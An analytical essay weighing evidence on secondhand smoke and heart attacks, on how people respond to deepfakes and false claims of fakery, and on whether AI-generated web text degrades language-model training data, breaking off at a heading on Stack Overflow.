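Campaign groups turned these findings into warnings. In January 2006 Action on Smoking and Health, which wanted bans on outdoor smoking, announced that 30 minutes of drifting smoke could raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to a smoker's level. It attributed the claim to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). SmokeFreeOhio told the public that 20 minutes reduced the heart's ability to pump. The website TobaccoScam published the line "30 minutes exposure = stiffened, clogged arteries".

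Michael Siegel, a doctor at Boston University, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. His paper *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* (2007) accepts that years of secondhand smoke cause heart disease, but finds no evidence that one brief exposure could give a healthy nonsmoker a heart attack. The CDC had said only that 30 minutes of exposure changed the function of the endothelium, the lining of blood vessels, about as much as active smoking does. Siegel pointed out that a single high-fat meal also impairs the endothelium for up to four hours, yet nobody warns that one such meal can be fatal.

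Siegel was right about clogged arteries, which take years to develop. But he went too far in arguing that the Otsuka study refuted the campaigners because blood flow at rest had not changed. Flow reserve measures how much blood flow can rise when the heart needs more. The reduced reserve does not show danger either, because a healthy man whose blood flow can still more than triple has plenty to spare.

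In *TobaccoScam Responds to Challenge* (2007), Siegel quotes TobaccoScam's claims that its statements represented the scientific consensus, that he had never done research on the endothelium, and that even minor damage to it affects the immediate risk of a heart attack. A month later, in a reply quoted in *TobaccoScam Responds with Attack, But Does Not Address Substance of Criticism* (2007), TobaccoScam accepted the comparison with fatty food. Its representative had helped publish an early paper on the subject, in which the treatment was an Egg McMuffin. Neither reply, as Siegel quotes them, gave evidence that a healthy person's arteries can clog in half an hour.

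A committee that reviewed the evidence for the CDC gave a better answer in the Institute of Medicine's *Secondhand Smoke Exposure and Cardiovascular Effects* (2010). It agreed with Siegel that there is "no direct evidence" that a relatively brief exposure can bring on a heart attack, but considered the effect biologically plausible, mainly because of research on air pollution. Short exposures to fine airborne particles can trigger heart attacks, and secondhand smoke contains many particles of similar size. Siegel had used air pollution to argue the opposite, saying that nobody would warn the public that it might set off a fatal heart rhythm. The committee's evidence suggests that such a warning would be reasonable for vulnerable people.

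Siegel distinguished healthy people from those with severe heart disease, who he agreed might be at risk. The committee also weakened this distinction, since many people have heart disease without symptoms and would consider themselves healthy. In a study of 15,152 first heart attacks in 52 countries, even people exposed to smoke for one to seven hours a week had 24 per cent higher odds of a nonfatal attack. But these people were exposed repeatedly, and the committee could not say how long an exposure has to be to raise the risk.

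Siegel and the antismoking researcher Stanton Glantz were both among the Institute of Medicine's outside reviewers, though the institute did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. The exaggeration continued anyway. In *Institute Of Medicine Report Confirms Secondhand Smoke Causes Heart Attacks In Nonsmokers*, the American Lung Association said the committee had concluded that relatively brief exposure "can cause" acute coronary events, when the committee had called this plausible.

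### Telling fakes from real

Experiments on synthetic media also measure people's reactions within minutes, usually in people who had no part in making the fake. The simplest experiments test whether people can recognise a fake.

*What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises earlier studies of how well people tell AI-generated still images from real photographs, and the results vary widely. In the largest study, 50,444 people correctly identified 76 per cent of AI-generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs. In an experiment with faces, untrained participants were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and training on the flaws in generated images raised accuracy to 59 per cent. Accuracy for images was also slightly below chance in a study of 3,002 people in several countries. The choice of images probably explains much of the variation, because a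 group scene has more places to find a mistake than a single face.

These percentages also go out of date. In *Is this real?*, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos from a collection whose fakes were real recordings with swapped faces, altered expressions or replaced audio. Success in judging those clips is weak evidence that people can judge videos that a newer program has generated from scratch.

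A warning that makes people more suspicious could help them catch fakes while reducing their trust in genuine photographs. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because someone who calls every picture fake still scores 50 per cent on an even mixture. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that tested for this. It compared five kinds of short training, including written guidance on common flaws, a game, and practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. Lessons about particular flaws will lose their value as image generators stop making those mistakes.

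### Recognising a fake and believing it anyway

A deepfake may harm the person it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a 2021 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands to watch either a genuine political address or an altered one. The American fake made Representative Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The deepfakes hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

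*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that a deepfake still influenced viewers who had been warned it was fake. Researchers asked participants whether a man was guilty of a crime, and they also told one group that a real video was a deepfake.

These results count against proposals that rely on labels, such as requiring AI companies to mark generated images. Viewers can learn from a label that an event never happened and still keep the impression that the video left. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports a related finding from a survey of more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved readers' views by almost 10 points, and labelling them as AI-generated made no difference, even though most readers believed the labels. This is weaker evidence against labels on deepfakes, because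 a good argument about paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, whereas a fabricated confession is worthless once the viewer knows where it came from.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes might also help people deny something true, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Because convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on video can call the video fake. Voters would then lose a way of holding politicians to account, even if they had never used an AI system.

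*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians keep more support when they falsely deny a true scandal. It reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant an invented response from the politician. He either said nothing or called the story false, by suggesting that nobody can know what is true any more or by accusing his opponents of smearing him. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to him.

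Against written reports, the two claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable. In the final experiment, claims of misinformation also reduced the share of people who believed the politician had made the remark, from 44 per cent to about 36, although the earlier experiments had found no clear change in belief.

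When used against video, the claims produced no clear gain in support in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

It is unclear how much of this has to do with AI. A politician can dismiss a newspaper article as fake news without any help from deepfakes, and the claims failed mostly against video, where deepfakes ought to help. Another of the experiments compared three responses to a written report: a claim of misinformation, a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation beat the plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. AI can be responsible for the dividend only if "that's fake" works better than "I didn't say it", and these experiments do not establish that it does.

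Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to dismiss the liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they recruited 182 people through German-language social media and a survey website, and showed them a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring during a speech. Participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read a response in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

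This is the best evidence so far that the liar's dividend extends to video, but the comparison with an apology exaggerates the effect. A politician who apologises after an allegation of drunkenness appears to confirm it, and there was no group in which the politician said nothing. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the gain came from people doubting the video. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by apologising.

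| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Alternative response | Gain from "nobody can know" | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, four studies pooled | Text | Silence | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Video | Silence | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2022 | Video | Silence | No clear gain | 0.14 |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 | Not tested |
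| Grohmann and colleagues, 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1.0 | Not tested |

The gains are in standard deviations of support, except in the last row, which shows perceived leadership ability in standard deviations converted from the published statistics.

Neither team found clear evidence that false claims of fakery cause a general loss of trust in news. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation had no effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but an apology may raise trust by confirming that the press had reported the story correctly. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either. Their participants who doubted the genuine video trusted the media less, but people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake. There is more reason to worry about warnings.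 Grohmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which awareness of the threat of misinformation made people less inclined to believe accurate information.

### Is attention the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. In their view, demand and attention limit misinformation, not supply. There were already far more false stories online than anyone could read, and most people did not seek them out, so adding more that nobody opens would make little difference.

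The web counts fit this argument, because AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest links. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

*Beyond Credibility* partly tests the claim about quality. Researchers gave 802 people the same false message from the same politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video, or a real video in a false context. Participants found the deepfake and the crude edit unconvincing, yet both left them with a false belief. Misleading people therefore did not require sophisticated technology, as Simon and his co-authors would expect. But the deepfake also lowered viewers' opinion of the politician, so better fakes may do some additional harm.

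The argument from attention is strongest for false articles that compete for readers. It does not apply to a sexual deepfake passed around a school, which can injure the girl it depicts even if only thirty people see it. Nor does it apply to the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, which requires only that people know fakes exist. Election results are also a crude measure of influence, because a fake that lowered a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point would usually be impossible to detect in them. Evidence from 2024 also cannot show how better and cheaper video generators will affect later campaigns.

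### From minutes to years

In the third experiment of the John Carter study, 223 people in Britain each earned £1 for a six-minute questionnaire. The Pelosi experiment ran for a week, which is long for this field. The claim that synthetic media erodes public trust concerns years of exposure, and it is hard to say whether short experiments overstate or understate the harm. Participants pay close attention to a clip they might have scrolled past at home, which exaggerates its effect. But they see it only once, and repetition tends to make a claim seem more accurate. Years of fakes might instead teach people to discount them. Decades of studies of smokers' wives and others showed that repeated exposure to smoke does lasting harm, but there is no comparable body of evidence for synthetic media.

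A field experiment could narrow the gap by removing synthetic media from people's social media feeds for a year, since feeding them fakes for that long would be unethical. Researchers could recruit 15,000 adults who agree to install a program that filters their feeds. For a random half, the program would hide posts that a detector flags as synthetic. For the others, it would hide the same number of posts chosen at random, so that seeing fewer posts would not explain any difference between the groups.

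Every three months, researchers would ask participants to sort real clips from fakes, judge whether claims from recent news are true or false, and rate their trust in named newspapers and broadcasters. They would also show participants a genuine recording that a politician has denied and ask whether they think it is real. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 12,500 people, so 15,000 would allow for dropouts. Within each half, researchers could send randomly selected participants a monthly warning that fakes are common, to see whether warnings reduce trust in genuine news.

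The result would probably understate the harm. If the detector caught only 60 per cent of synthetic posts, participants would still see the other 40 per cent. They would also hear about fakes from friends and on television. The detector would hide some genuine posts by mistake, so researchers would need to check a sample of what it removed.

Filtering people's feeds would not show much about the liar's dividend, because both groups would live in a country where most people have heard of deepfakes. Researchers could instead repeat the same video experiment every year with new participants. In February 2021, 22 per cent of Schiff and colleagues' participants had never heard of algorithms that produce fake video. By November 2022 the figure was 8 per cent, although the two samples came from different survey platforms. By including one group that sees a plain denial and another that sees no response,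 researchers could test whether false claims that real videos are fake work better as awareness spreads.

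## Experiments and theory on training data: do models spoil the data others will use?

The deepfake experiments showed people a fake. Machine-written text could also harm people who never see it, by spoiling the data developers use to train language models. Most of that data comes from the web, where about 24 per cent of archived pages now contain AI text. If this text is less useful for training than the human writing it displaces, publishing it degrades a resource that other people use.

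Several groups could bear the loss. Companies and universities that start building models now would have worse training data than firms that gathered their pages before 2022. Speakers of languages with little text online would have less human writing to offset generated text. People who ask a model for a translation or for medical information could get worse answers because of pages that strangers published. The big AI companies could be harmed too, although they sell the tools that produce the text. Each has some reason to avoid spoiling its own future data, but a weak one, because its competitors share the damage.

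Researchers call the feared result model collapse. In a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Monica Attard repeats another name, "Habsburg AI", for systems that become inbred. She also writes that about 52 per cent of information on the internet is now AI-generated, but the survey behind that figure covered English-language articles, a much narrower category than web pages.

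### Copying a bell curve

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a model with only two numbers. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of *n* adults and fits a bell curve to them, defined by its average and its variance (how widely heights spread around the average). The researcher then draws *n* invented heights from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the invented ones, and repeats the process.

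Each new curve is on average slightly narrower than the last. The researcher measures the spread of a batch around the batch's own average, which fits those particular heights better than the true centre does. As a result, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) every round:

expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each round removes 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so about 60 per cent is left after 50 rounds (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), and very tall and very short people have become rarer in the data. With n = 10,000, 99.5 per cent of the variance would be left after 50 rounds.

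The standard correction for this shrinkage is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that this keeps the expected variance constant, but that the variance in each individual run still goes to zero. This happens because every round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a gain of 10 per cent followed by a loss of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent. After 50 rounds with n = 100, the typical run has kept about 60 per cent of its variance, while a few runs whose variance grew keep the average at 100 per cent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the samples get larger. The typical run matters more than the average to a developer, who trains only one sequence of models.

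In text, the process removes rare words. Suresh and co-authors show that a word is more likely to survive the more often it occurred in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds of copying. The chance is about 82 per cent for a word that occurred ten times and about 16 per cent for one that occurred once.

By the same mathematics, the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse would be slow for developers who train on trillions of words. *Position* (2025), a paper about what people mean by model collapse, takes a simple model like this at face value and concludes that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat". Rare items can still disappear long before total collapse.

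### Nine generations of a small model

Real language models have sources of error besides small samples. A model may be too simple to represent its data, or its training procedure may favour the wrong patterns, and these errors can compound over generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, was the first widely read demonstration of this.

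The researchers started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), they had the model write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next generation on that dataset and had it write its own, repeating the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

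The researchers scored each generation of the model on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts what comes next. A score of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after. When later generations learned only from generated text, the score worsened by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original articles into every round, it worsened only slightly.

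The samples also got worse. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To rule out repeated phrases as the cause of the collapse, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves, but this doubled the perplexity.

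The experiment's design made collapse likely. Each generation in the main experiment was trained only on its predecessor's output, as if every website replaced its text each year. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording before the next model can learn it. They chose not to train large models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions, although they were confident that those models would collapse too. The experiment is good evidence that collapse can happen, but it provides little evidence of how fast it would happen on the real web.

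Shumailov and colleagues also concluded that whoever trained a model before the web filled with generated text would have a "first mover advantage". They expected the damage to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, because rare events disappear first and are often relevant to those groups.

### Adding to the pile instead of replacing it

Developers rarely throw old data away. Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two approaches, replacing the data in each generation and adding to it.

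Researchers trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. After each generation, the newest model wrote as much text as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old data, prediction error on the original kind of story rose with every generation, but when they were added to the old data, the error stayed level or fell. The growing amount of data does not fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly than when the data was replaced without growing.

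Simple arithmetic explains the result. Suppose each model only has to learn an average, and each new batch of generated data brings one unit of squared error from random sampling. If each batch replaces all the earlier data, the errors add up to ten units after ten generations. If each batch instead joins the earlier data, the batch at generation *i* is only 1/i of the total, so it moves the average 1/i as far and adds 1/i² units of error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends that limit to a wider family of statistical models.

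| Generation | New human data each round | Original data plus all generated data | Growing pile, all generated | Data replaced each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 5.2 | 100 |

The table gives squared error as a multiple of the first generation's. Accumulation prevents collapse if the first generation is the baseline, because the error levels off at 64 per cent above its starting point. But the tenth generation's error is about 15 times what it would have been if people had written the same amount of new text. Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from this choice of baseline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts as collapse any error much larger than the same amount of natural data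 would give.

An argument about harm to others should compare today's web with the web as it would have been without the generated pages. If nobody would have written those pages by hand, a model builder who could recognise and skip them would lose nothing. The pages do more damage if they replace human writing, and falling contributions to question-and-answer sites are some sign that this is happening.

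Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of celebrities' faces, keeping the original photographs slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in obvious ways, such as sex, but lost details such as glasses. TinyStories was an easy test for text because its "real" data were already synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories at a kindergarten reading level, with few rare facts or unusual phrases to lose.

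### One per cent

A result that sounds much more alarming came out the same year. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that collapse can occur when as little as 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic. They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output, on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When the dataset is very large compared with the number of inputs, the result is approximately:

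test error ≈ ordinary error + (synthetic share)² × mismatch

The ordinary error shrinks towards a minimum as the dataset grows. Extra data does not reduce the mismatch, which is the gap between the relationship in the real data and the one in the synthetic data. Once the ordinary error is small enough, the mismatch dominates and a bigger dataset stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse.

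Their result is correct but easy to misread. The second term is the mismatch multiplied by 0.0001 when the share is 1 per cent and by 0.058 when it is 24 per cent, which is 576 times as much. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of 0.1 per cent for the same result, but the exact number hardly matters because the formula has no threshold. Any share sets a minimum error, which is tiny when the share is tiny.

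The formula is compatible with what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, since an error can stay bounded without ever falling to zero. It implies that developers with the most data should notice contamination first, because their ordinary error is smallest. Dohmatob and colleagues found that contamination usually harms larger models more, though the trend can reverse for extremely large ones. Their supporting experiments used small language models trained on generated children's stories. How well these results apply to a commercial model depends on the mismatch, which should shrink as the programs that write web text improve, and on how much generated text the developer removes.

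### Synthetic text on purpose

Developers also train models on generated text deliberately. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Meta, tested which kinds help by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic text was ordinary web pages that a language model had rewritten as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers. The rest was textbook chapters that the model invented from little more than keywords taken from web pages.

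Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least with a lot of data. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary pages. Textbook chapters alone were notably worse, and so was a mixture with two-thirds textbook chapters. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters beat ordinary pages once the dataset passed about 20 billion tokens, although the advantage appeared to shrink for larger models.

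A rewritten page keeps the facts from the human-written original, whereas a generated textbook chapter contains only information the model already had. That probably explains why mixtures heavy in textbook chapters performed badly. Web pages that a person drafted and a chatbot polished should do less harm to a training corpus than pages a company generated from a list of search terms, even though a detector may flag both. The comparison favors synthetic text because the ordinary pages came from unfiltered Common Crawl data, and rewriting also cleaned them up. The study also covered only one generation of copying, so it cannot show whether errors build up over several.

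Developers can also check generated material before they use it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a program writes a large bank of practice questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets verified answers from a strong labeller. Every new model starts from the same base, rather than from its predecessor's parameters, and trains on all the verified answers so far. Restarting from the base interrupts the chain in the bell-curve example, and so does verification, which can catch wrong answers before training.

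### What a filter leaves behind

These safeguards do little for a builder who downloads a large share of the web without knowing what is in it. *SynthSentry* (2026) makes this objection to most published remedies for collapse, which assume that the practitioner controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for correct answers. The remaining option is to filter the data with a detector.

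Suppose that 20 per cent of the pages in a collection contain AI text and a builder deletes every page that a detector flags. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of AI texts in English tests, which would cut the AI share to about 6.5 per cent. It caught 36 per cent in other languages, which would cut the share only to about 14 per cent. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues tried, caught just 15 per cent of the AI texts in a multilingual collection. Using it would leave a share of 17.5 per cent, which is hardly worth the computing time, so Visokay's team decided not to run it on non-English pages.

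Filters also remove human writing. Open Pangram, for example, wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the older pages that mixed English with another language. Developers can accept such losses in a language with plenty of text, but when a language has only a few thousand pages online, deleting a quarter of the genuine ones may do more damage than leaving the generated text in.

Speakers of small languages therefore have a reasonable complaint in theory. Their languages start with fewer examples of each word, so rare words would be lost sooner, and the available filters are worse. But AI text is still less common outside English. The language-model experiments described above all used English, so the size of the effect in, say, Welsh or Yoruba is a guess.

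### Falling loss at the leading laboratories

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published evidence that the company is not having trouble improving its models. Companies that train the largest models should have such trouble if generated text is already ruining training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

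*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. AI text spread across the web faster than before over the same months.

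Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen over time. He notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. The improvement therefore comes from the stage that trains on web text, where any damage from contamination should appear. Two leading laboratories have now published curves with no sign of collapse, which is strong evidence against the prediction that generated text would soon halt their progress.

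A falling loss is weaker evidence that the text does no harm, because it is the net result of better methods, bigger training runs and whatever the data contribute. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump at OpenAI happened because the company fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of stored-up research in quick succession. If so, the loss curve could have bent downwards just as sharply with slightly worse data, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen with a cleaner web.

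The choice of test text also limits the evidence. A company's private code is unlike a web page about a local festival or an article in Yoruba, so a model could lose many rare facts without scoring worse on the code. Some of that code may also be machine-written, and training on generated text would make a model good at predicting it.

Unlike OpenAI, smaller builders cannot afford large filtering projects, licensed archives and people who write new material to order. Still, the first-mover advantage is smaller than Shumailov and colleagues feared, because anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022. Those snapshots give a university a largely human-written corpus for free, but no reliable text about later developments such as new laws, medicines and software.

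*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes a theory in which model collapse also affects people, by continuously narrowing the range of ideas in society at large. Dolezal's team found that AI-assisted pages were more alike in meaning than other pages, which would fit this theory. But a single model that hasn't collapsed would produce the same similarity by writing thousands of similar marketing pages.

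### Sites that close their doors

A corpus can also get poorer because website owners withdraw from it. An owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) may visit which parts of a site. Obeying the file is voluntary, though Common Crawl and the main AI companies say they follow it.

Attribution is much easier here than for model collapse because many owners name the AI companies' crawlers in the file, so nobody needs a detector to see what the owners are reacting to. It is harder to say who is at fault. A newspaper that blocks crawlers is protecting its own work, but the block also hurts researchers and small developers who took nothing from the newspaper.

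Closure can also make contamination worse. Suppose that 24 of every 100 pages contain AI text, and that a quarter of the human-written pages close while all other pages stay open. The open web then has 81 pages, and the AI share has risen to about 30 per cent without anyone generating a new page. The assumption that only human-written pages close is crude, but the sites with the most to protect are likely to be those with original reporting and expert writing.

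The loss would also be uneven. A student who asks a small open model about the French Revolution would probably lose little, because many pages on it would stay open. A doctor who asks the same model about a new treatment could get a worse answer if the main medical publishers had closed their sites. A large company could avoid the problem by paying the publishers for a licence.

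## Before-and-after studies: smoking bans and the arrival of ChatGPT

Researchers run a natural experiment when they treat an outside event as if an experimenter had arranged it. For example, one city bans smoking and the next city does not, or a company releases a chatbot that people in some countries cannot easily use. Such events provide something close to a comparison for some effects of smoke and of AI. A natural experiment can cover whole populations for years, but researchers have to accept whatever comparison group is available. For some questions there is none. Nobody can say exactly how models would have turned out on a web without generated text, because there is no second web to compare.

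### Comparing two changes

Suppose one town bans smoking in bars and restaurants and a smaller town nearby does not. These invented figures give heart-attack admissions in both.

| | Year before the ban | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with a ban | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Town without a ban | 100 | 90 | −10% |

Admissions fell by 20 per cent in the first town after the ban, but they also fell by a tenth where the law didn't change, perhaps because doctors were prescribing better drugs. On that trend, the first town would have had 180 admissions without the ban. It had 160, so the estimated effect is 20 fewer admissions, or 11 per cent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares one change with another.

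The comparison works only if the two towns would have changed in the same proportion without the ban, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can see whether the towns moved together in earlier years. They can also pretend that the ban came a year early, or look at an outcome the ban should not affect, such as broken hips. If the method finds an "effect" in either case, something other than the ban is driving the result.

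### Helena, Montana

Helena banned smoking in workplaces and public places in June 2002, and the ban ended on legal grounds that December. The city had only one hospital, which made heart attacks easy to count. According to *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a policy review, residents had heart attacks at a rate of 80 a year before and after the ban and 48 a year during it, which is 40 per cent lower. Heart attacks among patients from outside the city did not fall.

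The study's best feature is that heart attacks returned to their old rate after December. A new drug or a gradual decline in smoking might explain the fall in June, but not the later rise.

The study's main weakness is its small numbers. The ban lasted six months, so a rate of 48 a year means 24 people, when about 40 would have been usual. With so few cases, the true fall could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 60 per cent. A 40 per cent fall is also more than secondhand smoke alone could plausibly explain. Even if everyone in Helena had breathed enough smoke to raise their odds of a heart attack by 24 per cent, as in the 52-country study, removing it would have prevented only about a fifth of the attacks. Smokers who cut down could also have contributed to the fall.

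A drop within months is more believable than a drop of that size, because smoke acts quickly on people who already have heart disease. Siegel cites an experiment in which five minutes of secondhand smoke made the aorta, the body's main artery, 21 per cent less elastic in patients with angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The aorta recovered within 15 minutes.

### Larger studies, smaller effects

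Later studies covered more people and mostly found smaller falls. Loomis and Juster (2012), in *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions*, tracked hospital admissions in Florida and New York for more than three years after statewide laws. *Impact of a Partial Smoke-Free Legislation on Myocardial Infarction Incidence* covers Girona, Spain, where a partial ban began in 2006. Both studies compared each place with its own past, so another change at about the same time could explain part of the result. *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction* pools 18 studies.

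| Place | Compared with | Change in heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Helena, six months | Patients from outside the city | −40% |
| A Colorado community | A community without a ban | −27% |
| Florida, after three years | Its own earlier trend | −18.4% |
| New York, after three years | Its own earlier trend | −15.5% |
| Girona, 2006–2008 | The same area, 2002–2005 | −11% |
| 18 studies pooled | Various | −13% |
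| United States, national data | Regions without bans | No significant change |

Earlier pooled estimates ranged from 15 to 27 per cent. The pooled paper cites an estimate that a ban could reduce heart attacks by at most 18 or 19 per cent. In 2012 New Hampshire Public Radio reported on a review of 45 studies, which found that heart-attack admissions fell by 15 per cent and admissions for lung diseases by 24 per cent.

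Pooling studies does not help if researchers tend to publish results only from towns where admissions fell. *Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans* (Shetty, DeLeire and colleagues, 2011) tested for this using national databases and found no statistically significant short-term fall in heart attacks or deaths after workplace bans. It then split the national data into samples about as small as those in the published studies, and found that large increases in heart attacks after a ban were as common as large decreases. Chance alone would therefore produce some large falls like Helena's, and also some towns where a ban seemed to cause heart attacks. Results of the second kind rarely appear in journals.

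This does not show that bans do nothing. Many employers had already restricted smoking, so a law may have changed little in the average workplace. Medicare records also suggest that bans had an effect. Among patients aged 65 or older, heart-attack admissions fell by 20 to 21 per cent in the three years after new bans, while admissions for hip fractures hardly changed. Cigarette taxes and other measures could have contributed over those three years, though.

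The Institute of Medicine committee reviewed this evidence in 2009. In its report brief, quoted by the nonsmokers' rights group NJ GASP in *Institute of Medicine report concludes smoking bans reduce heart attacks*, the institute concluded that "smoking bans reduce heart attacks" and called the saving in lives "undeniable". The full report, on the National Academies website, is more cautious. The committee listed imperfect comparison groups, simultaneous antismoking measures, and possible publication bias among the studies' weaknesses. Bans probably do reduce heart attacks, but the evidence for that is much better than for any particular percentage, and 40 per cent is almost certainly too high.

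Most of these studies also counted everyone's heart attacks, including those of smokers, who may have smoked less because of the ban. Only a fall among nonsmokers supports an argument about harm to others. In Girona, heart attacks fell among nonsmokers.

Bar staff provide more direct evidence, because a ban changes the air they work in all evening. After New York's 2003 law, hospitality workers had far lower levels of cotinine, a marker of smoke exposure. Doctors examined San Francisco bartenders before and after California's ban reached bars in 1998, and found less coughing and wheezing and slightly better lung function afterward. Knowing about the ban may have affected how the bartenders described their symptoms, but it is less likely to have affected the lung measurements.

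### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

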